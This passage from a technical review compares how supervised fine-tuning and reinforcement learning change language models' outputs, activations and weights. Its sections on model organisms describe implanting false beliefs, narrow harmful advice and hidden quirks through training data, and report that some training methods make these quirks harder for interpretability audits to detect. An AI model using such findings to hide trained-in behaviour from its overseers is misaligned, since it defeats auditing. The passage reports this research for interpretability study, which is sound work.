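where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the weights. In directions where $F$ is close to zero, the weights can move a long way with almost no effect on the outputs. The converse inference fails as well. Adding a constant to a few output logits can change every answer while leaving all the earlier activations exactly as they were. Besides, researchers usually measure KL on prompts from the new task, and the internals may have changed in ways that only other prompts would reveal.

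In the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict forgetting from internal changes instead of KL. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, and two measures of activation change explained 52% and 55%, compared with 96% for KL. If internal change had closely followed KL, it should have predicted forgetting nearly as well. The same amount of activation change also went with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods.

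There is, however, direct evidence for the argument's conclusion, from activations rather than outputs. The same researchers ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through a base language model and through SFT and RL models with similar accuracy on the new task, then checked whether each trained model still represented the same paragraphs as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the base model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal, because the RL model had learned from its own responses and the SFT model from fixed outside data. A smaller change inside the model also doesn't require a smaller KL, since in one comparison of circuits, discussed later, RL kept more of a circuit intact despite moving further in KL.

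A KL figure also does not identify which solution a model has learned, because two models can move equally far from the base model and end up with different methods. Theoretical work from 2026 addresses this question using models simple enough for exact proofs.

### Which strategies survive training

Cheng and colleagues treat a response as a choice of strategy followed by an answer. A mathematical problem might allow algebra or exhaustive search, for instance. In their model, training changes how likely each strategy is for a given prompt, while the features that describe the prompt stay frozen. The RL result assumes a KL penalty whose weight shrinks towards zero, and the proofs require the feature vectors of different training prompts to be orthogonal, meaning that they have no overlap. (The researchers say the analysis extends to vectors that are merely linearly independent.)

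On a training prompt, RL then ends with only the valid strategies, in the same relative proportions as in the base model, while SFT ends with only the strategy in the demonstration.

A model's behaviour on a new prompt depends on how much the prompt's features overlap with those of the training prompts. In RL, a strategy gets support from every overlapping training prompt on which it was valid, whereas in SFT it gets support only from those on which the teacher demonstrated it. In both cases, the model keeps only the strategies with the most total support.

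Suppose the base model, given a new problem, would choose algebra with probability 0.3, search with 0.2 and proof by cases with 0.5. In training, algebra and search both worked on every problem, proof by cases never did, and the teacher always demonstrated search. RL ends with 0.6 on algebra and 0.4 on search, while SFT ends with search alone. If only algebra can solve the new problem, RL chooses correctly 60% of the time and SFT never does. If only search can solve it, SFT always chooses correctly and RL chooses correctly 40% of the time. If the problem needs proof by cases, both methods have suppressed the only strategy that works. The theory predicts that RL can also cause forgetting, and that SFT can sometimes transfer better.

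Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics, using either SFT or an RL method called GRPO. GRPO improved both models' mathematics scores, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B made Gemma worse on every task outside mathematics. Its effects on Qwen were mixed, and the SFT-trained Qwen model beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test. The researchers suggest that SFT harmed Qwen less because the teacher came from the same model family. These runs can't isolate the effect of the training signal, since SFT used another model's text and a learning rate fifty times higher than RL's.

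They also compared the strategies in the Qwen model's responses before and after RL, using 240 questions and 16 responses to each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This is consistent with a theory in which RL removes invalid strategies, but the number would also fall if RL narrowed the responses to the most likely valid strategies. About 13% of the RL model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen samples can easily miss a rare strategy, so this doesn't show that RL created new ones. They didn't do the same analysis for the SFT models, so only the theory supports the contrast between the two methods.

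### Why SFT also learns style

A demonstration contains a strategy along with wording, format and other incidental choices, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of them. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* whether learning these incidental choices is enough to make a model forget, even if every demonstration is correct.

Liang and colleagues study a classifier that has several ways to express each of two meanings, such as "yes" or "yeah" for one and "no" or "nope" for the other. Each word has a score that is linear in the prompt's features, and the classifier outputs the word with the highest score. They split each score into a semantic part, shared by all words with the same meaning, and a style part that separates those words. On any given prompt, SFT and RL push the semantic part in the same direction, but the RL push equals the SFT push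 multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the correct meaning.

A reward for the correct meaning is the same for "yes" and "yeah", so if the model starts with no preference between them, the exact RL gradient never creates one. SFT copies the teacher's stylistic preference. If the teacher always writes "yes" but alternates between "no" and "nope", SFT raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "yeah" on prompts typical of the new task. On a prompt where the right answer is negative by a narrow margin, "yes" can then mistakenly outscore both "no" and "nope", even if the average score for the affirmative meaning hasn't changed.

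Liang and colleagues prove that this happens when the model starts with perfect accuracy and no style preference, the new prompts have a non-zero average in feature space, and the teacher has a stronger preference within one meaning than within the other. SFT then makes errors on both the old and the new task during an initial period of training, while RL makes none. With small enough steps, further SFT eventually brings the errors back to zero.

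In simulations of training on eight tasks in sequence, RL with updates averaged over many prompts caused no forgetting, while SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate. The gap disappeared when the teachers had no style preferences, which supports the proposed cause. With only 25 sampled prompts per task, RL also made errors, though fewer than SFT at each learning rate.

A pretrained language model already prefers some styles over others. RL without a penalty favours answers that are already probable, so it will tend to strengthen those preferences. We should therefore expect both methods to change style, with SFT adding the teacher's habits and RL exaggerating the model's own. If an SFT model's features differ more from the base model's than an RL model's do, some of the difference may reflect incidental habits rather than how the model solves the task.

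### Different learning curves, same mechanism

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training changes attention inside a one-layer transformer, whereas Cheng and Liang and their colleagues keep the features fixed. One of its tasks is k-parity, in which the input is a string of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The model isn't told which $k$ positions matter. Learning the answer in one go is very hard because the gradient contains almost no information about the relevant positions.

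Intermediate steps make the task manageable. If $k$ is 8, the model first writes the products of four pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs to get two numbers, and finally multiplies those two. For each number it writes, its attention has to find the two earlier numbers to multiply.

Lyu and colleagues show that a model can learn all three steps in a single RL update if each step receives its own reward. The reward for the second step depends on whether the model correctly multiplied the numbers it wrote in the first, even if those numbers were wrong. The model therefore gets useful feedback on the second step from the beginning.

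The paper's main version of SFT also lets the model write its own chain, but it compares each step with the true chain for that input. While the first step is wrong, the second step's target has no useful relation to the numbers the model is reading. The model must therefore learn the steps in order, one per update, which takes three updates in this example.

This contrast comes from the feedback, not from SFT or RL as such. Ordinary SFT of language models uses teacher forcing, so the model predicts each token after reading the correct earlier ones. With teacher forcing, SFT also learns every step at once. If RL rewards only the final answer, as in many recipes for reasoning models, the part of the gradient that identifies the target shrinks exponentially with input length, which makes parity hard to learn. With these more common choices, SFT learns faster than RL. Lyu and colleagues warn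 against attributing such differences to RL or SFT alone.

Whenever training succeeds in this model, both methods produce the same attention pattern. When the model writes a number, it puts about half its attention on each of the two numbers it must multiply and almost none on anything else. This is partly because the model has a single layer with fixed restrictions on where it can attend, which allows few other solutions. A large language model has far more ways to solve a task, but the example shows that SFT and RL can follow different learning curves and still produce the same internal mechanism.

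## When an internal difference counts as a trace of the method

Lyu and colleagues could prove what their one-layer model had learned. With a full-size language model, researchers have to take some measurement inside each trained model and compare the results, and they nearly always find a difference. Suppose a feature is twice as active in an SFT model as in an RL model that behaves the same way. A reader might draw any of three conclusions from this, and each needs its own control:

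- Training changed something inside the model. To show this, the researcher must take the same measurement on the base model, and the change must exceed the difference between two runs of the same recipe.
- The training signal caused the difference between the two models. This requires a comparison that holds the data, the dose and the other conditions fixed.
- The difference carries the behaviour. This requires an experiment that interferes with the feature and shows that the behaviour suffers more than it would from similar interference elsewhere.

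A large, reproducible change can still come from a peculiarity of the training data. It can also come from the training signal but play no part in how the model does its task.

### A graph of features that fire together

Most studies of what training does inside a model compare one base model with one trained model, so they can't show whether a second training run would have given the same result. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated their runs in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to write function calls, which are commands that run an outside program with the right arguments, and started every run from the same base model. They made five SFT runs of 29 optimiser steps on 900 examples, and two sets of four DPO runs on 398 preference pairs. They measured one DPO set after 12 steps and the other after 29 and 60. They also made six GRPO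 runs of 100 to 300 steps, one with a modified reward. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, while the GRPO runs changed all the weights.

To compare the models, the researchers gave each one the same 500 excerpts of general text. At the last token of each excerpt, they recorded the residual stream at layers 14 and 22 and used a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into 50 active features, out of 32,768 in the dictionary. They then computed a weight for every pair consisting of a feature $i$ at layer 14 and a feature $j$ at layer 22:

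$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} z_i(x)\, z_j(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of excerpts and $z_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is on excerpt $x$. For each excerpt, only the 2,000 largest products count. The 10,000 pairs with the largest weights form the edges of a co-activation graph. An edge means that two features tend to be active together, not that the earlier feature activates the later one.

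The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model alone, and the researchers used them unchanged on every trained model. Feature 500 is therefore the same direction in every graph, and the edges can be compared one by one. If $E$ and $E'$ are the edge sets of two models, the displacement between them is

$$D = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

The fraction is the Jaccard similarity. Displacement is 0 if the graphs share all their edges and 1 if they share none. A displacement of 0.06 means about 310 of the 10,000 edges have been replaced.

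### An RL signature that was already in the base model

After GRPO, the top 1% of active features at layer 22, about 22 of them, receive 42.9% of the graph's total edge weight. This concentration is not enough to conclude that RL channels the model's computation through a few hubs, although a significance test seems to support that conclusion. When Chen and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights among the edges of the base model's graph, the top 1% received only about 33% of the weight, and the actual share was 20 standard deviations higher.

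But that actual share was 42.7% in a model that had undergone no RL, and GRPO added 0.2 percentage points. The shuffling test can show that the concentration is unlikely to have arisen by chance, but not that RL caused it. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute to training only the change in a measurement from the base model, using the same autoencoders and texts for both. They call this the matched-base control.

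Some measurements can't show a change even if there is one. Researchers often count the active features per token to see whether training made a model's activity sparser. The autoencoders used here always select 50 features, so the count is 50 for every model, however it was trained. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped this measure for Qwen.

### How far apart two runs of one recipe land

Subtracting the base model's value still leaves run-to-run variation. Two runs of the same recipe can differ in the order of the data and the random starting values of the LoRA matrices. Even with the same seed, DPO training didn't give exactly the same result each time. The researchers measured the displacement between each pair of reruns of a recipe and called the range of results the rerun band. They checked whether each trained model was further from the base model than any two reruns were from each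 other.

| Model and training | Between reruns | From base to trained model | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
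| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The GRPO row has five runs because the researchers had deleted the sixth model before they computed these graphs.)

The distance between two SFT reruns is more than half the distance from either one to the base model. A researcher with only one SFT model might attribute all of its roughly 300 changed edges to SFT, although a rerun would share only some of them. Even so, SFT clearly changed the graph by more than the reruns differ from each other. The result held on Llama-3.1-8B, with different autoencoders and a preregistered plan.

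The result also held when they replaced the autoencoder's learned directions with random ones, and when they compared the layer-22 activations without any autoencoder. SFT therefore changed the activations reproducibly, but the result doesn't depend on features that represent anything recognisable. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models, could also be checked against a rerun band, though Chen and colleagues haven't done this.

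The DPO runs sit at the edge of their band, and the number of runs outside it has no clear relation to the dose. In an earlier version of the analysis, the counts were 0, 2 and 4 out of four, which looked like an effect that grew with training. The researchers then found they had computed some of the graphs on different types of GPU. Recomputing a graph from the same weights on another type moved it by 0.03 to 0.037, about as much as DPO did. When they computed every graph on one type, the pattern disappeared, and they withdrew the claim.

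A different GPU changes only tiny rounding errors, but these are presumably enough to reorder edges near the 10,000 cut-off. Almost any small disturbance may therefore produce a displacement of about 0.035 in this graph, which would explain why five times as much DPO training barely increased the displacement.

The set of trainable weights had a much larger effect. When the researchers ran SFT on all the weights instead of only the LoRA weights, with the same data, steps and learning rate, the displacement from the base model rose about fivefold, from about 0.06 to between 0.308 and 0.319. The displacements for LoRA SFT and LoRA DPO differed by less than a factor of two. The reruns also moved further apart with all the weights trained, to between 0.095 and 0.126.

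### What a handful of reruns can prove

The original SFT model's similarity to the base model is 17.8 standard deviations below the average similarity between reruns. The six comparisons between reruns aren't independent, because they all come from the same four runs. If they were independent draws from a bell curve, a gap this large would be almost impossible by chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the size of the effect can't make up for having so few runs.

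Their null hypothesis is that training changes the graph no more than rerunning the recipe does, so the base model behaves like one more run. The $k$ reruns and the base model are then exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change any probabilities. Call a model the odd one out if it is further from each of the others than any of those others are from one another. Two models, $a$ and $c$, can't both be the odd one out. Take any third model $g$. If $a$ is the odd one out, $a$ is further from $g$ than $c$ is, and if $c$ is the odd one out, the reverse is true. At most one of the $k+1$ models can hold this position, and each is equally likely to hold it. The probability that it is the base model is therefore at most

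$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Four reruns can't guarantee a $p$-value below 0.2, however large the change. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs. Their distances from the base model ranged from 0.057 to 0.064, while the 190 pairwise distances among them ranged from 0.030 to 0.039, so $p$ is at most 1/21, or about 0.048.

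The null hypothesis is somewhat artificial, because all the runs start from the base model, so it can't be one of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and rest their claim on the size of the change, its replication in Llama, and the comparison with DPO.

That comparison needs no rerun band. At 29 steps, all four SFT reruns had moved further from the base model than all four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two labelled groups of four, and only two of them separate the larger displacements completely from the smaller ones. If the method made no difference, the probability of complete separation would be at most 2/70, or about 0.029. (The researchers chose this test after seeing the results.)

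The two recipes therefore had different effects on the graph. But SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's, which by itself could change the model more. The two methods also trained on different data, and only SFT used dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. Because of these differences, matching the number of steps doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

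### Why the GRPO result doesn't mean "no change"

All five GRPO models are within their rerun band, so the researchers detected no change larger than run-to-run variation. This is much weaker than showing that GRPO changed nothing. If every GRPO run replaced the same 90 edges and another 90 of its own, each trained graph would differ from the base graph by 180 edges, and any two trained graphs would also differ from each other by 180. Half of the change would be the same in every run, yet no model would fall outside the band. The actual GRPO models had between about 170 and 200 changed edges, so a shared change of this size would be compatible with the results.

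To support a claim of no change, the researchers needed to choose in advance how small a change counts as negligible, then show that the true change was smaller. They did not run such a test. Their band for GRPO also mixes runs of different lengths and includes one run with a different reward. This probably widens the band, so a real effect is more likely to fall inside it.

There is also direct evidence that GRPO changed the model. Accuracy on 100 new function-calling questions rose from 53% to about 89%. Activations differed from the base model's by an average of 25.5 per token for GRPO and 41.9 for SFT, in the same units. These figures come from one model per method, with no measure of how much they would vary across reruns, so they don't establish that SFT reliably changes activations more.

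Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about how behaviour relates to internal change, although GRPO appeared to teach the task better than SFT while changing the model less. SFT accuracy reached only 64%, an improvement too small to distinguish from sampling error. They draw no conclusion because they measured accuracy on function-calling prompts but displacement on general text, and when they built the graphs from function-calling prompts instead, results varied so much between runs that even the SFT change didn't stand out. The SFT and GRPO models also aren't matched in behaviour.

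Chen and colleagues also examined Tulu 3, a public series of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then RL. SFT displaced the graph by 0.33, and DPO displaced it by a further 0.20. Two versions of the RL stage, one with PPO and one with GRPO, added 0.04 and 0.09. This fits the idea that RL changes a model less, but there is only one SFT model and one DPO model, RL came after both, and the stages used different data. The two RL models were 0.10 apart, more than either was from the DPO model they started from.

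### Whether the changed edges do any work

There is good evidence that SFT produces a reproducible internal change. To find out whether this change is related to the model's behaviour, Chen and colleagues first looked at which edges SFT had removed from the graph but the GRPO models had kept. By weight, 63% of these edges led to a single feature at layer 22, which fires on most tokens and is associated with numbers, spaces and markup. The features at the other end mostly responded to boilerplate and common function words. One plausible explanation is that SFT had taught the model to give less weight to boilerplate.

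The researchers tested the connection by switching off the earlier features and measuring the effect on the layer-22 feature. The effect was no weaker in the SFT model than in the base model, even though the features were active together less often in the SFT model. A missing edge in a co-activation graph therefore does not show that one feature has stopped influencing another.

They also ran a larger, preplanned test on 4,816 new prompts. They disrupted the layer-14 features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph and measured how much the SFT model's output changed. These features clearly matter to the output, because with 10,000 edges, the average change was 12 times as large as when they disrupted random features that fired about as often, and the median change was 3.5 times as large.

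However, a feature can matter to the output without being part of anything that SFT created. If SFT had built a new mechanism from these features, disrupting them should do more damage in the SFT model than in the base model. The researchers allowed for general differences in sensitivity by comparing this damage with the damage from disrupting features specific to the base graph. By this relative measure, disrupting the SFT-specific features instead did less damage in the SFT model than in the base model, with both 5,000 and 10,000 edges. With 2,000 edges, the features specific to the base graph failed a preliminary check, so that version of the test was inconclusive.

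Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the structure of the activations changed, not that the mechanism did, and they stopped using the word "rewiring". Without the comparison with the base model, the twelvefold effect would have looked like strong evidence that SFT had built a new mechanism. Claims about which circuits a training method builds or preserves need the same comparison.

### Traces of the training data

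The reproducible SFT change could still come from the SFT signal or the training text. Chen and colleagues trained on 900 examples, all about function calling. They note that their signature may be a general bias from training on such a narrow topic, like the biases reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025).

Minder and colleagues studied 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice in one area, such as medicine or finance, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last had been trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

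The researchers gave each organism and its original model 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the organism's training. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the organism's and averaged the result over all the texts. They interpreted this average difference by converting it into the tokens it most resembles and by steering the organism with it on unrelated questions. For an organism with false beliefs about cakes, the conversion produced words such as "culinary", and steering made the organism answer a request for a joke about a barista with something like a baking manual.

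Minder and colleagues tested how informative these clues were by giving them to GPT-5 and asking it to work out what the organism had learned. GPT-5 could also question both models. With the clues, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as when it could only ask questions, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

A difference that appears even on unrelated text is unlikely to be the mechanism that produces the trained behaviour. Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting. The training examples are all about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject whatever the prompt. Removing the shift made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data and better at predicting unrelated text, which supports this explanation.

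If the shift comes from the uniformity of the data, more varied data should reduce it, even with the same training signal. Minder and colleagues added pretraining text to the training set, and this mostly removed the shift, though in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. An SFT model trained on a narrow dataset could therefore differ from an RL model only because its data were narrower. The study has no RL runs, so it can't show whether RL on an equally narrow set of prompts would leave a similar shift.

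### Seven ways to train the same quirk

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave models the same quirk by different methods and tested how easily inspection tools could find it. The July 2026 version, described in an online summary, covers 54 of these models, or "organisms". A later version covers 61, plus 96 models that learned from the outputs of other organisms. The base models were OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The quirks were a set of false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

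There were seven training techniques:

- DPO with the quirk examples built into a model's original DPO stage, where they made up less than 2.5% of the data;
- DPO as a separate stage after normal training, with or without unrelated data;
- SFT on conversations that show the quirk, with or without unrelated data;
- SFT on documents that describe or imply the quirk, with or without unrelated data.

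None of the seven methods is online RL, so the study compares SFT only with preference optimisation. Szablewski and colleagues say that RL with verifiable rewards, one of the routes they haven't tested, may leave a different kind of signature.

For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the techniques produced the quirk about equally often on relevant prompts. On OLMo, the reference model trained with integrated DPO showed the cake quirk in 31% of responses, the Italian food quirk in 12% and the submarine quirk in 81%. Most of the other organisms were within six percentage points of the reference for their quirk. This procedure matches the organisms by overall score, the loosest of the four grades of sameness, and the researchers suspect that they still behave differently in other ways. The researchers excluded the submarine organisms trained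 on documents because, on OLMo, an observer could often identify the quirk from ordinary outputs alone.

They then applied four inspection tools. An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations at an intermediate layer directly into token probabilities, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for what later layers would do. The fourth tool was steering with the average activation difference, as Minder and colleagues did.

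Organisms that expressed a quirk equally often varied widely in how easily the tools found it. With both the activation oracle and steering, the quirk was nearly always hardest or second hardest to find in organisms trained with integrated DPO. The oracle identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on these organisms, compared with an average of 41.1% across the trained organisms. The ranking of the other techniques changed between quirks and sometimes between the two base models. SFT didn't consistently leave a more readable trace than DPO.

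Szablewski and colleagues repeated the cake experiments with two more random orderings of the data, and most results barely changed, so the differences between techniques are unlikely to be noise from data order. But the tools were generally poor at finding the cake quirk in any organism, which leaves less room for the results to vary. The researchers also didn't repeat the runs for the other quirks.

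Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the quirk much harder to find in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues, who found that the quirk became clearly harder to find with only one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk, whereas Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of each. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that the organisms with mixed data still expressed the quirk as often. Some of Minder and colleagues' organisms learned the behaviour less well after mixing, which would make it harder to find.

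Using the same technique, the researchers trained the submarine quirk into some models with conversations adapted from existing datasets and into others with synthetic conversations. The quirk was generally harder to find in the models trained on synthetic data, although both groups showed it about equally often.

The 96 additional models give the clearest evidence that data can matter independently of the training signal. Szablewski and colleagues had trained organisms write responses that showed their quirks, then used SFT to train student models from the other family on those responses. All the students learned through SFT on conversations, and the researchers tried to match how often each student and its teacher showed the quirk. Yet the activation oracle identified a student's quirk in 28.9% of attempts when the teacher had learned from conversations through SFT, and in only 5.6% when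 the teacher had learned through DPO.

The researchers suggest that organisms are easy to read partly because their original training text is stylistically unnatural, and that a student trained on a teacher's ordinary writing doesn't pick up that style. Students of SFT teachers may still inherit some of it, since their teachers had copied it. Whatever the reason, the fivefold difference arose between models that had all trained with the same SFT loss.

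## Changes in weights and features

Training changes a model's weights, so researchers can look for its effects by subtracting the old weights from the new. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT. Both runs used the same school-level mathematics problems, prompt template, batch sizes and random seed, and both could change every weight.

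### Which matrices move

Rajani and colleagues measured how far training moved seven weight matrices in each layer, three in the MLP and four in the attention heads (query, key, value and output). They used a normalised Frobenius norm, which is based on the square root of the sum of squared changes. Under both methods, the query and key matrices moved most, especially in the middle layers. SFT made much larger changes than RL overall and also moved the MLPs in the middle layers more.

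Queries and keys determine which tokens an attention head reads from, while values and outputs determine what it passes on. The researchers suggest that GRPO may teach the heads to attend to different tokens while still passing on the same information. SFT reduced the model's scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU more than GRPO did. The researchers hypothesise that changes to the middle MLPs, which earlier research links to factual recall, might have damaged what the model knew.

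Rajani and colleagues tested both ideas by repeating the SFT run with parts of the model frozen. When they trained only the query and key matrices, the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell below the original model's, and most other scores got worse too. Training only the matrices that change most is therefore not enough to learn the task. Freezing the middle MLPs raised the score on GPQA-Diamond above the original model's, but results on the other knowledge tests stayed poor. They call the outcome inconclusive. A frozen MLP can still produce different outputs if the layers before it have changed, so this test couldn't fully isolate the MLPs' role. They didn't try freezing with GRPO.

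The difference in size between the SFT and GRPO updates has several possible causes. SFT trained on responses written by DeepSeek-R1, whereas GRPO used the model's own. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high, 0.00005 against 0.000001. The researchers tried higher rates for GRPO, but training remained unstable and the model ended up worse than it started. The original model had already been through RL, and the study doesn't report a range of variation across repeated runs. More strikingly, the query and key matrices changed most under both methods, despite the differences in text and learning rate.

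### How many weights move

Another approach is to count how many weights changed, regardless of how far they moved. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after a stage of training, treating a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while what the researchers call RL left 68.5% to 96% unchanged.

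They count DPO, ORPO and other preference-optimisation methods as RL. Only four of their ten "RL" models were trained with online RL, and in these between 68.5% and 86% of the weights did not change. The 86% figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model with GRPO for more than 8,000 steps.

Mukherjee and colleagues investigated why so few weights changed by comparing training on text similar to the model's own writing with training on less familiar text.

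| Method | Model | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The model's own | 91.2% |
| SFT on filtered samples, in repeated rounds | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The model's own | 69.4% |
| SFT | Llama-3.1-8B | Unlike the model's own | 6.8% |
| DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Close to the model's own | 81.4% |
| DPO | Zephyr-7B | Unlike the model's own | 7.7% |

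SFT can therefore leave most weights unchanged, and DPO can change nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the number of weights that change depends mainly on how close the training text is to the model's own output. They found that KL penalties and gradient clipping, which also limit how much training changes a model, made little difference. In their GRPO runs, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it.

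This is strong evidence against explaining the difference by the training signal alone. But it doesn't establish what role the text plays, because the models' training recipes also differed, and the learning rate matters a great deal.

### Rounding and the learning rate

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that rounding erases any change to a weight $w$ smaller than roughly $|w|/256$, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02.

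Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate. At Rajani and colleagues' GRPO rate, a weight of 0.02 would need about 80 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed, compared with only two at their SFT rate. Small steps can add up because the training program usually keeps a more precise copy of each weight. Two runs could therefore move the same weights in the same directions, yet one would appear to have changed far fewer of them.

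Miahi and Belilovsky measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters during GRPO training. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same rounded value. That second figure stayed above 98.5% when the researchers generated new responses only once every 32 steps, so the effect doesn't depend on having new responses at every step. These figures compare one step with the next, and many more weights change over a whole run.

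In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by raising the learning rate in RL, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They add that Shenfeld and colleagues found that most of the sparsity also disappeared with 32-bit weights, but using those weights didn't improve the model's performance.

Zhu and colleagues also object to counting unchanged weights with a fixed tolerance of 0.00001. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so a weight that changed can be counted as unchanged. With a tolerance that scales with the weight, they found that SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 36% to 92%. In the closest comparison, between two published models trained on mathematics from Qwen3-14B-Base, SFT left 18.8% unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%.

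RL therefore does change fewer weights, but much of the difference may come from its lower learning rate. That rate depends partly on the method, because RL tends to become unstable when its steps are large, so developers have to keep the rate low. Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five RL models trained from the same starting model on different data and found that the runs tended to change the same weights. In the query matrices of one layer, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of changed weights was 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. The changed weights also formed visible stripes along rows or columns. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the pretrained model, which biases where RL makes changes.

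But rounding alone would produce some overlap, because small weights need the smallest updates to change their rounded values, and every run starts with the same small weights. A baseline that treats all weights as equally likely to change doesn't account for this.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two RL models at the same layer are nearly orthogonal. This is compatible with the overlap, since two runs can change the same weights by different amounts and with different signs. We would also expect it of two unrelated updates, because random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. More surprisingly, *Sparsity Curse* claims that SFT models converge on shared directions. If so, updates may differ more between RL runs than between SFT runs, even though RL changes fewer weights.

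### Few changed weights, large changes in computation

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model's computation has changed. If a layer multiplies its input by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, adding 1 to every diagonal entry changes only about 0.02% of the weights. But this adds the whole input vector to the output, so nearly every output number changes.

The RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues studied resemble the diagonal example. Most weights stayed the same, but the changes weren't confined to a few directions. In four models trained with GRPO, DPO and two related methods, the average rank of the updates (the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change an output) was over 99% of the maximum.

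The researchers also retrained two models from their starting points, one with DPO and the other with PRIME, an online RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. They allowed only the weights that had changed in the original run to move. Both models matched or beat the original runs on every test. The remaining weights therefore didn't have to move for the model to learn, but this doesn't mean that the learned change was small. The retrained models also didn't end up with quite the same weights as the originals. In the PRIME model, 9.5% of all weights differed from the original run, although most weights were frozen and couldn't differ. If about 77% were frozen, as the published PRIME model suggests, the difference affects around two-fifths of the weights that could move.

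Which weights RL changes also depends on how the model's computation is expressed in its weights. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices without changing its outputs. When they trained the rotated model with RL, the weights that changed no longer overlapped with those that changed in the original. A list of changed weights therefore can't by itself describe what a model has learned, because RL can change different weights in two models that compute the same thing.

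The singular value decomposition offers a measure that doesn't depend on individual entries. It breaks a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Zhu and colleagues found that RL also disturbed the strongest directions less than SFT did. Training only weights outside those directions, chosen partly for being small, closely followed ordinary RL, while training only weights linked to the strongest directions worked worst. These results are better evidence that RL and SFT differ in kind than a count of changed weights is. However, the comparison still includes SFT models that learned from other models' text.

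### Activations depend on the measure too

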